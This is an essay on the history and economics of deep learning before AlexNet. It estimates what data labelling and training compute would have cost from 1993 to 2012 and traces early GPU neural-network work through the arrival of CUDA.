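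Pretraining was useful when labels were few, and Hinton's group was still using it for speech in 2012. It also gave people a way to train deep networks when most thought this could not be done. But AlexNet did not need it, so 2006 should not be counted as the year deep networks for photographs became possible. In a prologue added to a 2017 reprint, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes the disappointments of the 1980s to a shortage of labelled data and computing power, and says it was wrong to conclude that training from random starting weights was too hard.

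### Karpathy's copy of the 1989 digit reader

One way to separate the effects of methods from those of data and computing is to give an old network modern methods and change nothing else. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this in 2022 with LeCun's 1989 network.

The original network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights. LeCun's group trained it in 23 passes over 7,291 greyscale images of digits, each 16 pixels square, and tested it on 2,007 others. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on the CPU of a fanless laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster.

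It could not be an exact copy. The original digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, the larger collection that LeCun's group used in 1998, and drew the right number at random. The 1989 paper also declines to explain which filters read which maps, and he had to guess. His copy made 82 errors on the test digits, against 102 in the original, close enough to serve as a baseline. He then added modern methods one after another:

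| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's original (1989) | 102 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 | 4.1% |
| with a modern measure of error | 87 | 4.4% |
| and an automatic step size for each weight | 72 | 3.6% |
| and copies shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.2% |
| and dropout with rectified units | 32 | 1.6% |
| Karpathy's copy with 50,000 training digits | 54 | 2.7% |
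| All the changes with 50,000 training digits | 24 | 1.25% |

Modern methods cut errors by about 60% with the same training digits and no extra computation to read each digit. Training took almost four times as long, which in 1989 would have meant nearly twelve days instead of three. Training on seven times as many digits, without the modern methods, cut errors by about a third.

Some of the improvements are older than their order in the table suggests. The modern measure of error penalises the network according to the probability it gives to the right answer, and Glorot and Bengio trace its advantage to a 1988 paper. Here it led to overfitting, removing every error on the training digits but making the test result slightly worse. The largest reduction, from 72 errors to 43, came from adding shifted copies of the digits, which LeCun's group was doing within the decade. Rectified units on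 their own made no substantial difference, so Karpathy credits dropout with most of the last reduction. That reduction was only eleven errors, few enough for luck to have played a part. The automatic step sizes come from Adam, a procedure published in 2014 that AlexNet did not use.

Karpathy did not train a larger network of the same kind, though he expected further gains to require one. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have reached the limits of the computers available. LeNet-5 provides some evidence of what a larger network could do. With six times as many weights and far more training digits, it achieved an error rate below 1% without dropout or rectified units. It was tested on different digits, so this result cannot safely be compared directly with Karpathy's 1.25%, but researchers in the 1990s evidently had another way to reach low error rates.

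Tests on small digits cannot settle what would have happened with photographs. A digit fills its picture, is seen from the front and comes in only ten kinds, while a dog in a photograph may be half hidden, in shadow or seen from behind. Karpathy notes that several later inventions matter only in networks much larger than this one, which has fewer than 10,000 weights. Dropout helps most in big layers, which this network doesn't have. Karpathy also knew in advance which methods would work, so he did not have to search for them at three days or more for each attempt.

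### How small the picture collections were

Photographs vary so much that a network needs far more examples of them, and for most of the period nobody had enough with reliable labels.

| Collection | Year | Pictures | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1998 | 70,000 | 10 |
| Caltech 101 (photographs) | 2004 | about 9,000 | 101 |
| NORB, cluttered version (toys) | 2004 | about 350,000 pairs | 6 |
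| PASCAL VOC (photographs) | 2007 edition | about 10,000 | 20 |
| Tiny Images (32 pixels square) | 2008 | 80 million, mostly mislabelled | tens of thousands |
| ImageNet, first release | 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 |
| ImageNet, contest training set | 2010 | 1.2 million | 1,000 |

Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC were the standard tests for recognising objects in photographs, and AlexNet's training set was more than a hundred times as large as either. Tiny Images was much larger than AlexNet's training set, but it labelled each picture with the search word that had found it. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, put the share of its pictures that matched their labels at 10% to 25%.

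People had also labelled many photographs that researchers could not use. In the ESP game, described in 2004, two players who could not see each other's answers typed words for the same picture and scored when their words matched. Players labelled millions of pictures this way without pay, but the public could get only 60,000 of them. The labels were also coarse, because players in a hurry type "bird" rather than "sparrow", and some were ambiguous, such as "bank", which could mean a riverside or a building. Even so, by 2004 there was a cheap way to label pictures in bulk.

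Evidence on how well networks do with less data is indirect. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures for each of ten classes, Hinton and colleagues' convolutional network had an error of 16.6% without dropout, while the best published figure was 18.5%. That lead was too small to make a field change direction. LeCun's ten-layer network also gave the field little reason to change, since it only matched the methods then popular.

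Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with one extra layer on 15 million pictures before finishing its training on the contest set, which was about a twelfth of the size. This lowered the top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses, from 18.2% to 16.6%. None of these comparisons varies the amount of data alone, but they suggest that networks needed somewhere between tens of thousands and a million labelled photographs before their advantage became large.

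### What ImageNet took to label, and what it might have cost in 2000

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, keeping nouns for things people can see and count, and planned to have students check pictures found through image search. According to Understanding AI, she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years, so they used Amazon Mechanical Turk instead, a website opened a couple of years earlier where people worldwide do small tasks for small payments. The work then took about two years and produced 14 million labelled pictures, each checked by three people.

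That is 42 million checks, or about 57,500 a day for two years. At two seconds each, they would take about 23,000 hours, nearly twelve years of full-time work for one person. This leaves out most of the labour, because it doesn't count the pictures that the checkers rejected. Deng and colleagues report that only about one search result in ten was right, and that they collected over 10,000 candidates for each category to keep about 600.

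They saved effort by varying the number of votes per picture. At least ten people judged a sample of pictures from each category, which showed how reliable a few votes were for that category. If two people said a picture showed a "cat", it was 97% likely to be correct. For "Burmese cat", two votes gave only 83%, so those pictures went to more people. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were correct.

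Neither 18 years nor two is a fixed property of the task. Nine times as many students would have done the work in two years, had Princeton been able to find and pay them. Mechanical Turk made labour cheaper and much easier to hire, but the contest set of 1.2 million pictures would have had a price in 2000 too, and a rough one can be worked out from four assumptions:

- One candidate in ten is right, as in Deng and colleagues' searches, so the team needs 12 million candidates.
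- Two people look at each wrong picture and three at each right one, making 25.2 million checks.
- A check takes two seconds, with many pictures on the screen at once.
- Checkers earn $10 an hour, about twice the American minimum wage at the time.

This gives 14,000 hours of work and $140,000 in wages. With three checks per candidate, five seconds per check and pay of $15 an hour, wages rise to $750,000. Two years' pay for someone to write the software and supervise might add $150,000. Disks would have added only about $6,000, assuming 50 kilobytes for each of the 12 million candidates, or 600 gigabytes in all, at $10 a gigabyte.

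The assumption about candidates is the weakest. Google's image search opened only in 2001, and the web in 2000 held far fewer photographs than the billions available to Deng and colleagues. If only one candidate image in fifty had been right, the cost would have risen from the original $140,000 to about $670,000, and there might not have been enough pictures of rare categories, such as single breeds of dog, however much a team spent. A team could have chosen more common things for its 1,000 categories, or settled for 200.

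Understanding AI calls the cost before Google and Mechanical Turk "hugely expensive" but gives no figure. A cost between $300,000 and $1 million seems more likely, which is a lot for a university laboratory but modest for a large company. There was also little reason to spend the money, because no network had yet done well on photographs.

### The reception in 2009, and the last ingredient

Li met this lack of enthusiasm even when the pictures existed. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". The leading vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009 but gave it a poster instead of a talk. She then started a contest using the images, which drew 11 teams in 2010 and fewer in 2011. The winners in both years used support vector machines and improved only slightly on earlier work, and Li began to wonder whether she had been wrong to bet on ImageNet.

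Her later claim that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data" is too sweeping. The Tiny Images dataset already had 80 million pictures by 2008, and Krizhevsky and colleagues write that researchers had widely recognised the shortcomings of small collections. ImageNet also had a respectable start, with a poster at a leading conference and 11 teams in its first contest. Many researchers do seem to have doubted that the methods then in use would gain much from so many pictures, and for two years the contest results supported that doubt.

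The first ImageNet pictures became available in June 2009, and the contest set of 1.2 million followed in 2010. Researchers began using rectified units for image recognition the same year. Dropout was published in July 2012, so everything needed for the full gain was available about three months before AlexNet's makers presented it to vision researchers. The ingredients other than dropout were available in 2010, but the gain without it was smaller, since the network that Hinton and colleagues trained without dropout only came close to the 2010 contest winner.

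## What the computing would have cost in earlier years

Dropout and rectified units can be dated by their publication, but the availability of computing power has to be tracked by its price. Between 1993 and 2012, that price fell so far that a training run only a government could have afforded came within a student's budget. Calculating the price of the run in each year starts with the amount of arithmetic needed to train AlexNet.

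### The arithmetic in AlexNet

The hardware sets an upper limit. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Six days are 518,400 seconds, so the cards could have done at most

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 518,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

They must have done less, because a GPU spends part of its time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory.

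Counting AlexNet's operations gives a closer figure, about 1.43 billion FLOP for one picture. The first layer applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions. Each filter is 11 pixels square and covers three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the layer needs 55 × 55 × 96 × 363, or about 105 million, multiplications. All eight layers together need roughly 720 million multiplications and as many additions.

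Training costs more than that, because the backward sweep takes about twice as much work as the forward one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind that research group's database of AI systems, therefore multiplies the forward count by three. Krizhevsky and colleagues went through their 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, which gives

1.43 × 10^9 × 3 × 90 × 1.2 × 10^6 ≈ 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP.

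That is 28% of what the cards could have done in six days, or 34% if the run took five. This share is called the utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, so AlexNet's figure is believable, and even respectable for programs Krizhevsky had written himself.

By the same count, training LeNet-5 with 20 passes through 60,000 digits took about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. AlexNet took about 160,000 times as much.

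### Prices from 1993 to 2012

The cost of a training run in a given year is

cost = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar in that year.

Training AlexNet took 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP of useful work, on cards that could have done 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP in the same time. If earlier machines had used the same share of their capacity, they would also have needed the larger figure, so I divide it by the FLOP per dollar to estimate the cost. The FLOP per dollar depend on a machine's price, its speed and how long it stays in use, which I assume is three years.

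KASY0, a cluster of ordinary computers, cost a little under $39,500 in August 2003 and reached 471 billion FLOP/s on a standard test, or $84 for each billion FLOP/s. If it ran continuously for three years, or about 95 million seconds, each $84 would buy 9.5 × 10^16 FLOP, or 1.1 × 10^15 per dollar. At that rate, 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP would have cost about $1,500.

Similar records exist for 1997 ($30,000 per billion FLOP/s) and 2007 ($48). Prices for the years in between can be estimated from a general rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four price series and concludes that computing per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years since 1990. For GPUs, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. The GTX 580 cost $500 at its release in late 2010,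 or $0.32 per billion FLOP/s. At Epoch's rate, the same speed should have cost about twice as much on a GPU from mid-2008.

The table applies these prices to AlexNet, in dollars of the day and without electricity or staff:

| Year | Price of a billion FLOP/s | Share of a machine's three-year life | Machine that finishes in a month | Time on one good PC | Time on the fastest supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
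| 1993 | $300,000 | $5.2 million | $190 million | 1,600 years | 5 months |
| 1998 | $17,000 | $290,000 | $11 million | 130 years | 18 days |
| 2003 | $84 | $1,500 | $53,000 | 4 years | 13 hours |
| 2008, no GPU | $27 | $470 | $17,000 | 6 months | 27 minutes |
| 2008, GPU | about $0.60 | $10 | about $400 | 19 days | |
| 2012, GPU | $0.32 | $6 | $500 (one card) | 6 days (two cards) | 93 seconds |

The third column applies only to people who could share a machine that others would use for the rest of its working life. A group on its own would have had to buy the machine in the fourth column. The supercomputer times assume that AlexNet could have used every processor. This is unrealistic for the later machines, because Krizhevsky and colleagues adjusted the weights after every 128 pictures, too few to keep the 18,688 GPUs of the fastest machine of 2012 busy.

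These prices are approximate. The machine prices come from a list that AI Impacts calls "dubious" because many entries lack detailed sources. The price falls 200-fold between 1998 and 2003, whereas a rate of tenfold every four years would give an 18-fold fall. KASY0's builders had set out to make it cheap, and its processors, unlike those of 1997, could do several calculations at once. Another cluster cost only $1,000 per billion FLOP/s in April 2000, so the 1998 figure may be several times too high.

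The estimate also depends on the choice of series. AI Impacts found that FLOP/s per dollar rose tenfold only every 7.7 years over the longer period since the 1940s, and at that rate the 1993 machine would cost $63 million instead of $190 million. Similarly, the economist William Nordhaus estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that computing has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used.

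In another respect, the table overstates the speed of the old machines. Training LeNet-5 took two to three days on a 200 MHz processor, which works out at about 13 million FLOP/s. A 1998 PC with twice the clock rate might have managed 27 million, but the table assumes 112 million after losses. At 27 million FLOP/s, training AlexNet would have taken more than 500 years, not 130.

But errors of this size shift the dates by only two or three years, because computing prices fell so fast. In 1993 nobody would have paid for the run. By 1998 a national laboratory or a very large company could have paid for it, and by 2003 a machine that could do it cost about as much as a laboratory might spend on a piece of equipment. The labelled pictures would probably have cost between $300,000 and $1 million around 2000. The computing would therefore have cost more than the pictures in 1998 but less by 2003.

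### Paying for the failures

Those prices cover one run by someone who already knows it will work. As gwern argued, researchers also have to pay for the runs that fail. Published figures rarely help in estimating that extra cost, because papers often leave out the trial runs. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, for example, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) could record only the final run of each system.

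Suppose a group has two years to do 100 full-size runs. At six days per run, two GTX 580 cards could finish them in 600 days. In earlier years the group would have needed a machine capable of 2.6 trillion FLOP/s. That would have cost about $780 million in 1993, $44 million in 1998, $220,000 in 2003 and $70,000 in 2008, or less than $2,000 in 2008 with GPUs.

If prices fall tenfold every four years, doing a hundred times the work in the same time becomes affordable eight years later. The delay here is shorter because a search can take longer than a single run. Doing 100 runs in two years takes a machine only about four times as fast as doing one run in a month, and prices fall fourfold in about two and a half years.

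A hundred runs would have occupied ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1998, for almost five years. The Earth Simulator in Japan, the fastest of 2003, could have done them in 53 days if its owners had suspended its climate simulations for that long.

The number 100 is a guess, and some ideas may not need a full-size run. Researchers can try an idea on small pictures first, as Krizhevsky and colleagues did when they compared rectified units with tanh. If nine in ten ideas fail at that stage, testing 100 ideas takes little more computing than ten full-size runs.

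But a group in 2003 would have had worse methods. With tanh units, which took six times as long to train in that comparison, the search would have cost $1.3 million instead of $220,000. If computing costs fell tenfold every four years, waiting about three years would have offset that difference. By 2019, networks could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute, so someone in 2003 who knew those designs could have done the single run for about $1,200. Nobody knew them then, and people later found them by running many experiments on cheap GPUs.

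With tanh units, the 2008 search would still have cost more than $400,000 on ordinary processors, but under $10,000 on GPUs. So the computing became affordable in about 2008 for a university laboratory that had to work out the method itself, and only if it used GPUs. A large company could have paid for it on ordinary processors five years earlier.

### Memory, wiring and programming

Training AlexNet requires enough memory as well as a fast enough machine. Its 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. Training also stores a slope for every weight and a running average of its recent changes, which brings the total to 720 megabytes. The layers produce about 650,000 numbers for each picture, which the program has to keep for the backward sweep. For 128 pictures, these numbers take up another 330 megabytes, not counting any working copies.

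NASA's first cluster of ordinary PCs, built in 1994, had 256 megabytes of memory across its 16 machines, barely enough for the weights alone. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues split their network across two GTX 580 cards because the network they wanted didn't fit in the 3 gigabytes on one. Many graphics cards of 2008 had a gigabyte or less, so the cheap GPU run of that year would have required a smaller network or several cards.

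Clusters have more memory in total, but their machines must exchange results. The obvious way to share the work is to give each machine some of the pictures. After every batch of 128, the machines must combine their slopes for all 60 million weights, another 240 megabytes. A common office network of 2003 carried 12.5 megabytes a second, so sending the slopes once would have taken 19 seconds. Training involves about 844,000 batches, so the sending would have taken six months, even on a cluster that could do the arithmetic in one month.

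Dividing the work differently avoids most of this. The five convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic but hold only 4% of the weights. If the machines share out the pictures for these layers and divide the other three layers by units, the slopes they exchange for each batch shrink to about 9 megabytes, and sending them for every batch takes a week in total. But someone had to think of this method and program it. The other solution was to pay for a better network between the machines. Virginia Tech's System X, built from 1,100 Apple desktop computers in 2003, cost $5.2 million and reached 12.25 trillion FLOP/s. That is $424 per billion FLOP/s, five times KASY0's price, although part of the difference is because the System X figure is for more precise and therefore slower arithmetic.

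GPUs avoided the wiring problem by putting a great deal of computing on one card, but they were awkward to program before CUDA arrived in 2007, because each calculation had to be written as a graphics operation. Epoch AI leaves GPUs from before 2006 out of its price series, partly because it doubts that their speeds can be compared with those of later cards. Employing a programmer for a year at $100,000 would have cost about twice as much as the $53,000 machine of 2003. So judging by processor prices, a laboratory could have afforded a single run by 2003, but the full cost of a first attempt would have been several times higher.

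### The neural-network chips of the 1990s

Researchers knew at the time that they were short of computing. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* cites a 1990 observation by Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr that most people simulated neural networks on ordinary computers, whose limited speed kept the networks "relatively small". Several companies tried to solve this problem with special chips and machines. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, lists 17 from the late 1980s and 1990s, in addition to those in a table from 1988. The makers, including Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments, hoped to sell them for translation, speech and image recognition, and steering cars.

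Many of these chips did what a GPU does today. The N6400, the chip in the CNAPS machine from the American company Adaptive Solutions, had 64 small processors that all carried out the same command at once, each on its own numbers. This suited neural networks well because each processor could stand for one unit in a layer. The chip could send an input to all 64 processors, and each would multiply it by its own weight and add the product to its running total.

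The Swiss MANTRA I arranged up to 1,600 processors in a square grid. Each processor passed numbers to its neighbours, so the machine could fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. Chips for neural networks still use this arrangement. MANTRA I's processors were very simple, though, and processed each number one bit at a time.

Intel's analog ETANN chip calculated with electric currents instead of digits. In such a chip, a voltage stands for the input and the strength of a connection stands for the weight. The current through the connection is their product, and currents that meet in one wire add up by themselves. This method is very fast, but its imprecision worried designers then and still does.

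Low precision is a bigger problem for training a network than for running it. If a chip can distinguish only 64 levels of a weight between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.03 apart. Training mostly changes weights by much less than that, so the chip would lose those changes. It can still run a network trained elsewhere, because small errors in many weights tend to cancel out.

The N6400 was fast for its day. Its 64 processors ran at 25 MHz and each did one multiplication and one addition per tick, for a total of 3.2 billion operations a second. A good PC of 1993 ran at about 33 million FLOP/s, roughly a hundredth of that speed. Under the table's assumptions, training AlexNet would have taken 16 years on one N6400 and 1,600 years on the PC, and a few dozen N6400s might have finished within months.

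However, the comparison is generous to the chip, which worked with short whole numbers instead of decimal ones. It also had only 4 kilobytes of memory for each processor, or 256 kilobytes in all. That holds about 130,000 two-byte weights, which is enough for LeNet-5's 60,000 but less than a four-hundredth of AlexNet's. A larger network would have had to store its weights elsewhere and feed them in, often leaving the processors idle. The chips therefore suited the networks people were building in 1990 but not the ones that later beat other methods on photographs.

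The makers' reasons for giving up these chips are less well documented than how the chips worked, but the price of ordinary processors suggests one. A hundredfold lead lasts about eight years if rivals improve tenfold every four. By 2003 a good PC could do 12 billion FLOP/s, nearly four times the N6400's rate, and it did so with decimal numbers. To stay ahead, the makers would have had to redesign their chips every few years for the small number of customers who wanted neural networks, and that market probably shrank further once support vector machines came into fashion. Customers also had to learn to program an unfamiliar machine that might soon have no successor.

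GPUs avoided this problem because video game players paid for a new design every year or two. Neural network researchers benefited without having to be numerous or rich. In the 1990s, companies were willing to invest in special chips for neural networks because the field was popular, but there were too few buyers to sustain the investment.

### What researchers spent before and after 2010

Cheaper computing could help only the researchers who used it, and most in machine learning seem to have used very little. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems published between 1952 and early 2022. The compute used doubled about every 21 months (uncertainty range 17 to 29) up to 2010, and about every six months afterwards.

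On the trend line, a notable system at the end of 2009 took about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to train. The 2008 quad-core PC in the table could have done that in about two hours, even at 28% utilisation. Less than three years later, AlexNet took more than 2,000 times as much computation.

Estimates of how spending changed depend on the price series used. If computing per dollar grew tenfold every four years, it grew 100,000-fold between 1990 and 2010. Training compute on the trend line grew only about 2,500-fold, so the cost of a typical final run would have fallen to a fortieth of its 1990 level. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, find that over the longer period since 1969 the computing needs of neural networks grew in step with hardware, which left the cost of running them "largely stable". By either estimate, researchers were not spending more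 on each training run.

The evidence for these doubling times is limited. The trend before 2010 is based on only 19 systems, which Sevilla and colleagues chose for being well cited, historically important or better than anything before, so a large run that failed would not appear. Researchers may also have used cheaper computing to run more experiments instead of bigger ones. Many had little reason to run anything for longer, since a support vector machine trained on a few thousand pictures does not get better if it trains for a month.

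Researchers who did want large networks were held back by slow computers. Thompson and colleagues quote a 2009 complaint that deep networks were still "too slow for large-scale applications", which made researchers settle for smaller networks or fewer examples. They place the turning point at the move to GPUs, which at first gave a speed-up of 5 to 15 times. The complaint is fair for someone with one PC and no GPU, who would have needed six months to train AlexNet. Someone with $17,000 to spend on ordinary PCs could have cut that to a month, if the connections between the machines worked well enough.

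After 2010 researchers and their employers began to pay for much more computing. Training compute doubled every 5.7 months, or grew about 4.3-fold a year, while the amount of GPU computing a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining growth, a little over threefold a year, came from using more GPUs and running them for longer. Spending could grow that fast for years only because it had started so low.

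This makes the years just before 2010 a fairly clear case of a hardware overhang. Sevilla and colleagues prefer to date the start of the rise to 2010, before AlexNet, though they get almost the same doubling time if they start in 2012. They find no visible jump between the slow period and the fast one. AlexNet was large even for the new trend, using more than ten times the amount of computing at which their line for ordinary-sized systems starts in 2012.

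### How much computing 2012 had to spare

One way to gauge the overhang that remained in 2012 is to ask what a buyer with almost unlimited money could have done with that year's hardware. Two calculations use the same target, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is about the scale of the most advanced language models of the mid-2020s and some 200 million times AlexNet's training compute.

Epoch AI simulated the run on GTX 580 cards, the kind used to train AlexNet. Its program models how long the cards would take to calculate and to send numbers to one another, and looks for the largest run that fits into three months without losing too much time to sending. The largest run was 10^26 FLOP on about 16 million cards. At $300 each, the cards alone would have cost about $5 billion.

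MIT FutureTech, a research group that argues that hardware held AI back more than anything else, estimated that the run would have cost $12 billion on Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012. Titan had a top speed of 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation, one Titan would need about 470 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate is for many Titans running at once. Each cost $97 million and lasted seven years, which comes to about $14 million a year, plus $4 million a year for electricity. At that rate, 470 years of Titan time would cost $8.5 billion in 2012 dollars, or $12 billion in 2026 dollars.

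The two results are close partly by luck, because they count costs differently. Epoch AI counts the full price of graphics cards that would be used for only three months. MIT FutureTech counts only the part of each Titan's seven-year life that the computation would use. Finishing in three months would have required buying about 1,900 Titans, for more than $180 billion. If the full purchase price is counted for both, Titans are about 36 times as expensive as graphics cards.

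Most of that gap comes from the difference in price per unit of top speed. Titan cost $3.60 for each billion FLOP/s, about 19 times the cards' $0.19. Titan's price covers a complete machine with memory, cabinets and fast wiring, whereas the $5 billion leaves out the computers to hold the cards, the network between them and the buildings. Titan's speed is also given for 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than neural networks need, and its GPUs were about three times as fast at 32-bit arithmetic. The remaining factor of two comes from utilisation, because the simulated cards reach about half their top speed and Titan reaches a quarter.

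Several of these inputs are guesses. Epoch AI labels three of them "speculative": the share of its peak speed that a card can sustain (85%), the delay before each block of calculations, and the network delay. These matter a great deal when 16 million cards have to wait for one another, and nobody has ever run close to that many on one task. MIT FutureTech accepted the 25% figure for Titan after two language models had rated it reasonable. If the true figure were 10%, the cost would rise to $30 billion.

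A GTX 580 draws about 250 watts, so 16 million of them would have drawn 4 billion watts, the output of about four large nuclear reactors. Electricity for three months would have added roughly half a billion dollars. A buyer could hardly have found 16 million cards at the shop price.

Even so, a rich government could have found $5 billion or $30 billion in 2012, but the money would not have bought a modern language model. Both calculations leave out the method and the data. Researchers did not publish the transformer, the kind of network behind these models, until 2017, and nobody in 2012 had gathered and cleaned the trillions of words needed to train one. A network like AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures, would have used almost none of the computing power of the 16 million cards.

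AlexNet depended less on new methods, because convolution and backpropagation were decades old. But someone who bought the $53,000 machine in 2003 would still have had no ImageNet to train on, and only results on handwritten digits to suggest that a network would be worth the effort.

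## Networks trained on graphics processors before AlexNet

Researchers had been trying to run neural networks on graphics cards since about 2004. Few people noticed the early attempts, mainly because they brought little benefit. Until 2007, graphics cards were hard to program and not much faster than an ordinary processor running good code. Later, a card that sold for a few hundred dollars could do the work of a small cluster, which made training networks far cheaper. By 2010 a network trained on a single card had the lowest published error on handwritten digits, and by mid-2012 Microsoft and Google were using large networks in their speech products. Several groups had therefore achieved some of the gains before AlexNet.

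### Why the arithmetic suits a graphics chip

The Google engineer Jeff Dean explains in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) that neural networks use only a few kinds of operation. Most of the work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs has a million weights, which form a table with one row for each unit. Running the layer on one picture takes a million multiplications, each with a different weight. The inputs from 100 pictures form a second table, and multiplying the two tables takes 100 million multiplications with the same million weights.

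Reusing the weights matters because chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. The GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, could do about 600 billion operations a second. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reports that its main memory supplied about 100 billion bytes a second, which is 25 billion numbers of four bytes each. To run at full speed, the card therefore had to do about 24 operations with every number it fetched. It did only two per weight, a multiplication and an addition, when it processed one picture at a time, but 200 when it processed 100 pictures together.

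Backpropagation is also matrix multiplication. The program sends the error signals back to the previous layer by multiplying them by the same table of weights with its rows and columns swapped. It finds the slope for each weight by multiplying the error signals by the layer's inputs. Nearly all of these products are independent, so hundreds of small processors can compute them at once.

### Drawing a network on the screen

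Before 2007, programmers had to write a neural network's arithmetic as graphics operations to run it on a graphics processor. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored a network's weights as one texture, an image that a game would wrap around an object, and its inputs as another. They then had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For each pixel, a small program called a pixel shader multiplied the numbers in one row of the first texture by the matching numbers in one column of the second, added the products and output the sum as the pixel's colour. Another round of drawing applied the sigmoid.

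Oh and Jung's network detected text in pictures and video. It classified each point as part of a letter or not, using a window 11 pixels square around the point. An ATI Radeon 9700 Pro ran the network about 20 times as fast as an ordinary processor, even though the card spent 88% of its time preparing textures. But Oh and Jung used the card only to run a network they had already trained, and left training on a GPU to future work. They also don't describe how carefully they wrote the program for the ordinary processor.

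Other attempts were tied even more closely to particular hardware. Gauntt (2010) describes one from the same year that combined graphics commands with hand-tuned GPU assembly code, the instructions closest to the chip's own.

A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard at Microsoft trained a network this way. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), they explain that training a handwriting recogniser could take more than three weeks, depending on the language. They had tried special chips before, which they write "typically ends up in disaster". Graphics cards cost only $200 to $500. They also considered running support vector machines and several other methods on the GPU, but ruled them out because those methods fetch too many numbers from memory for each calculation.

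Their test network had two layers and classified MNIST digits. Training it required about twenty different shaders. Even adding up a row of numbers was awkward, because a shader working on one pixel could not pass its result to the next pixel. The program had to draw partial sums and then draw again several times to combine them.

With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times as fast as the team's own program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. With 200 units, it was only 1.3 times as fast. However, Intel sold a math library that made the Pentium about 2.2 times as fast. Compared with the Pentium using that library, the GPU was 1.5 times as fast on the larger network and slower on the smaller one.

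A rival card, the ATI Radeon X800, ran seven times as fast as the team's own program, but the network trained on it made about twice as many errors. The card stored numbers near 1 in steps of about 0.000015, so it lost small changes to the weights, as the neural-network chips of the 1990s had.

Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, extended the work to convolutional networks by turning convolution into matrix multiplication. Suppose a picture is three pixels square, with its pixels numbered 1 to 9 row by row. A filter two pixels square fits in four places. Listing the pixels it covers at each place gives a table with the rows (1, 2, 4, 5), (2, 3, 5, 6), (4, 5, 7, 8) and (5, 6, 8, 9). Multiplying this table by the filter's four weights gives all four outputs, and each additional filter adds a column of weights. The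 method wastes memory, since pixel 5 now appears four times, but it lets programmers use existing fast routines for matrix multiplication.

On an ordinary processor, this rearrangement and a good mathematical library made training 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. The GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, so the card itself increased the speed by only about a third. That was a small gain for months of writing shaders, and researchers who ignored GPUs in 2006 missed little. But Steinkraus and his co-authors expected the GPU's advantage to grow, because the latest generation of cards had already doubled it.

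### CUDA and its doubters

Nvidia announced CUDA on 8 November 2006 and called it the first C compiler for a GPU (NVIDIA, 2006). Programmers could now write in a common language instead of expressing their calculations in terms of triangles and textures. The processors on a card could also exchange data through small, very fast memories, which made it much easier to add up a row of numbers. The first cards that could run CUDA cost $599 and $449 (Associated Press, *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips*, 2006), and Nvidia aimed them at keen game players.

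CUDA grew out of Brook, a language from a Stanford project to use GPUs for general computing. A guest on Changelog's podcast *Practical AI* recalls that Ian Buck, the project's lead student, joined Nvidia and developed Brook into CUDA with colleagues there. Buck was also the second author of Microsoft's 2005 paper, so at least one of CUDA's developers had already trained a neural network on a graphics card.

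Nvidia still did not have neural networks in mind. Its announcement of a trial version listed oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modelling. Understanding AI reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was not specifically thinking about AI.

Investors disliked CUDA because they thought Nvidia was spending heavily to serve scientists, who were a small market. By the end of 2008 Nvidia's shares had fallen by 70%, but the financial crisis lowered almost all share prices that year, so CUDA explains at most part of the fall. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and board members worried that a corporate raider might buy the company. In a speech that Nvidia reported, Huang recalled that shareholders would have preferred him to improve profits.

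The date of the gain depends on when graphics cards became easy to program as well as when they became cheap. A graduate student could program one in a few weeks because one company kept paying to make that possible, despite its owners' doubts. If it had stopped, the computing would have been just as cheap but much harder to use.

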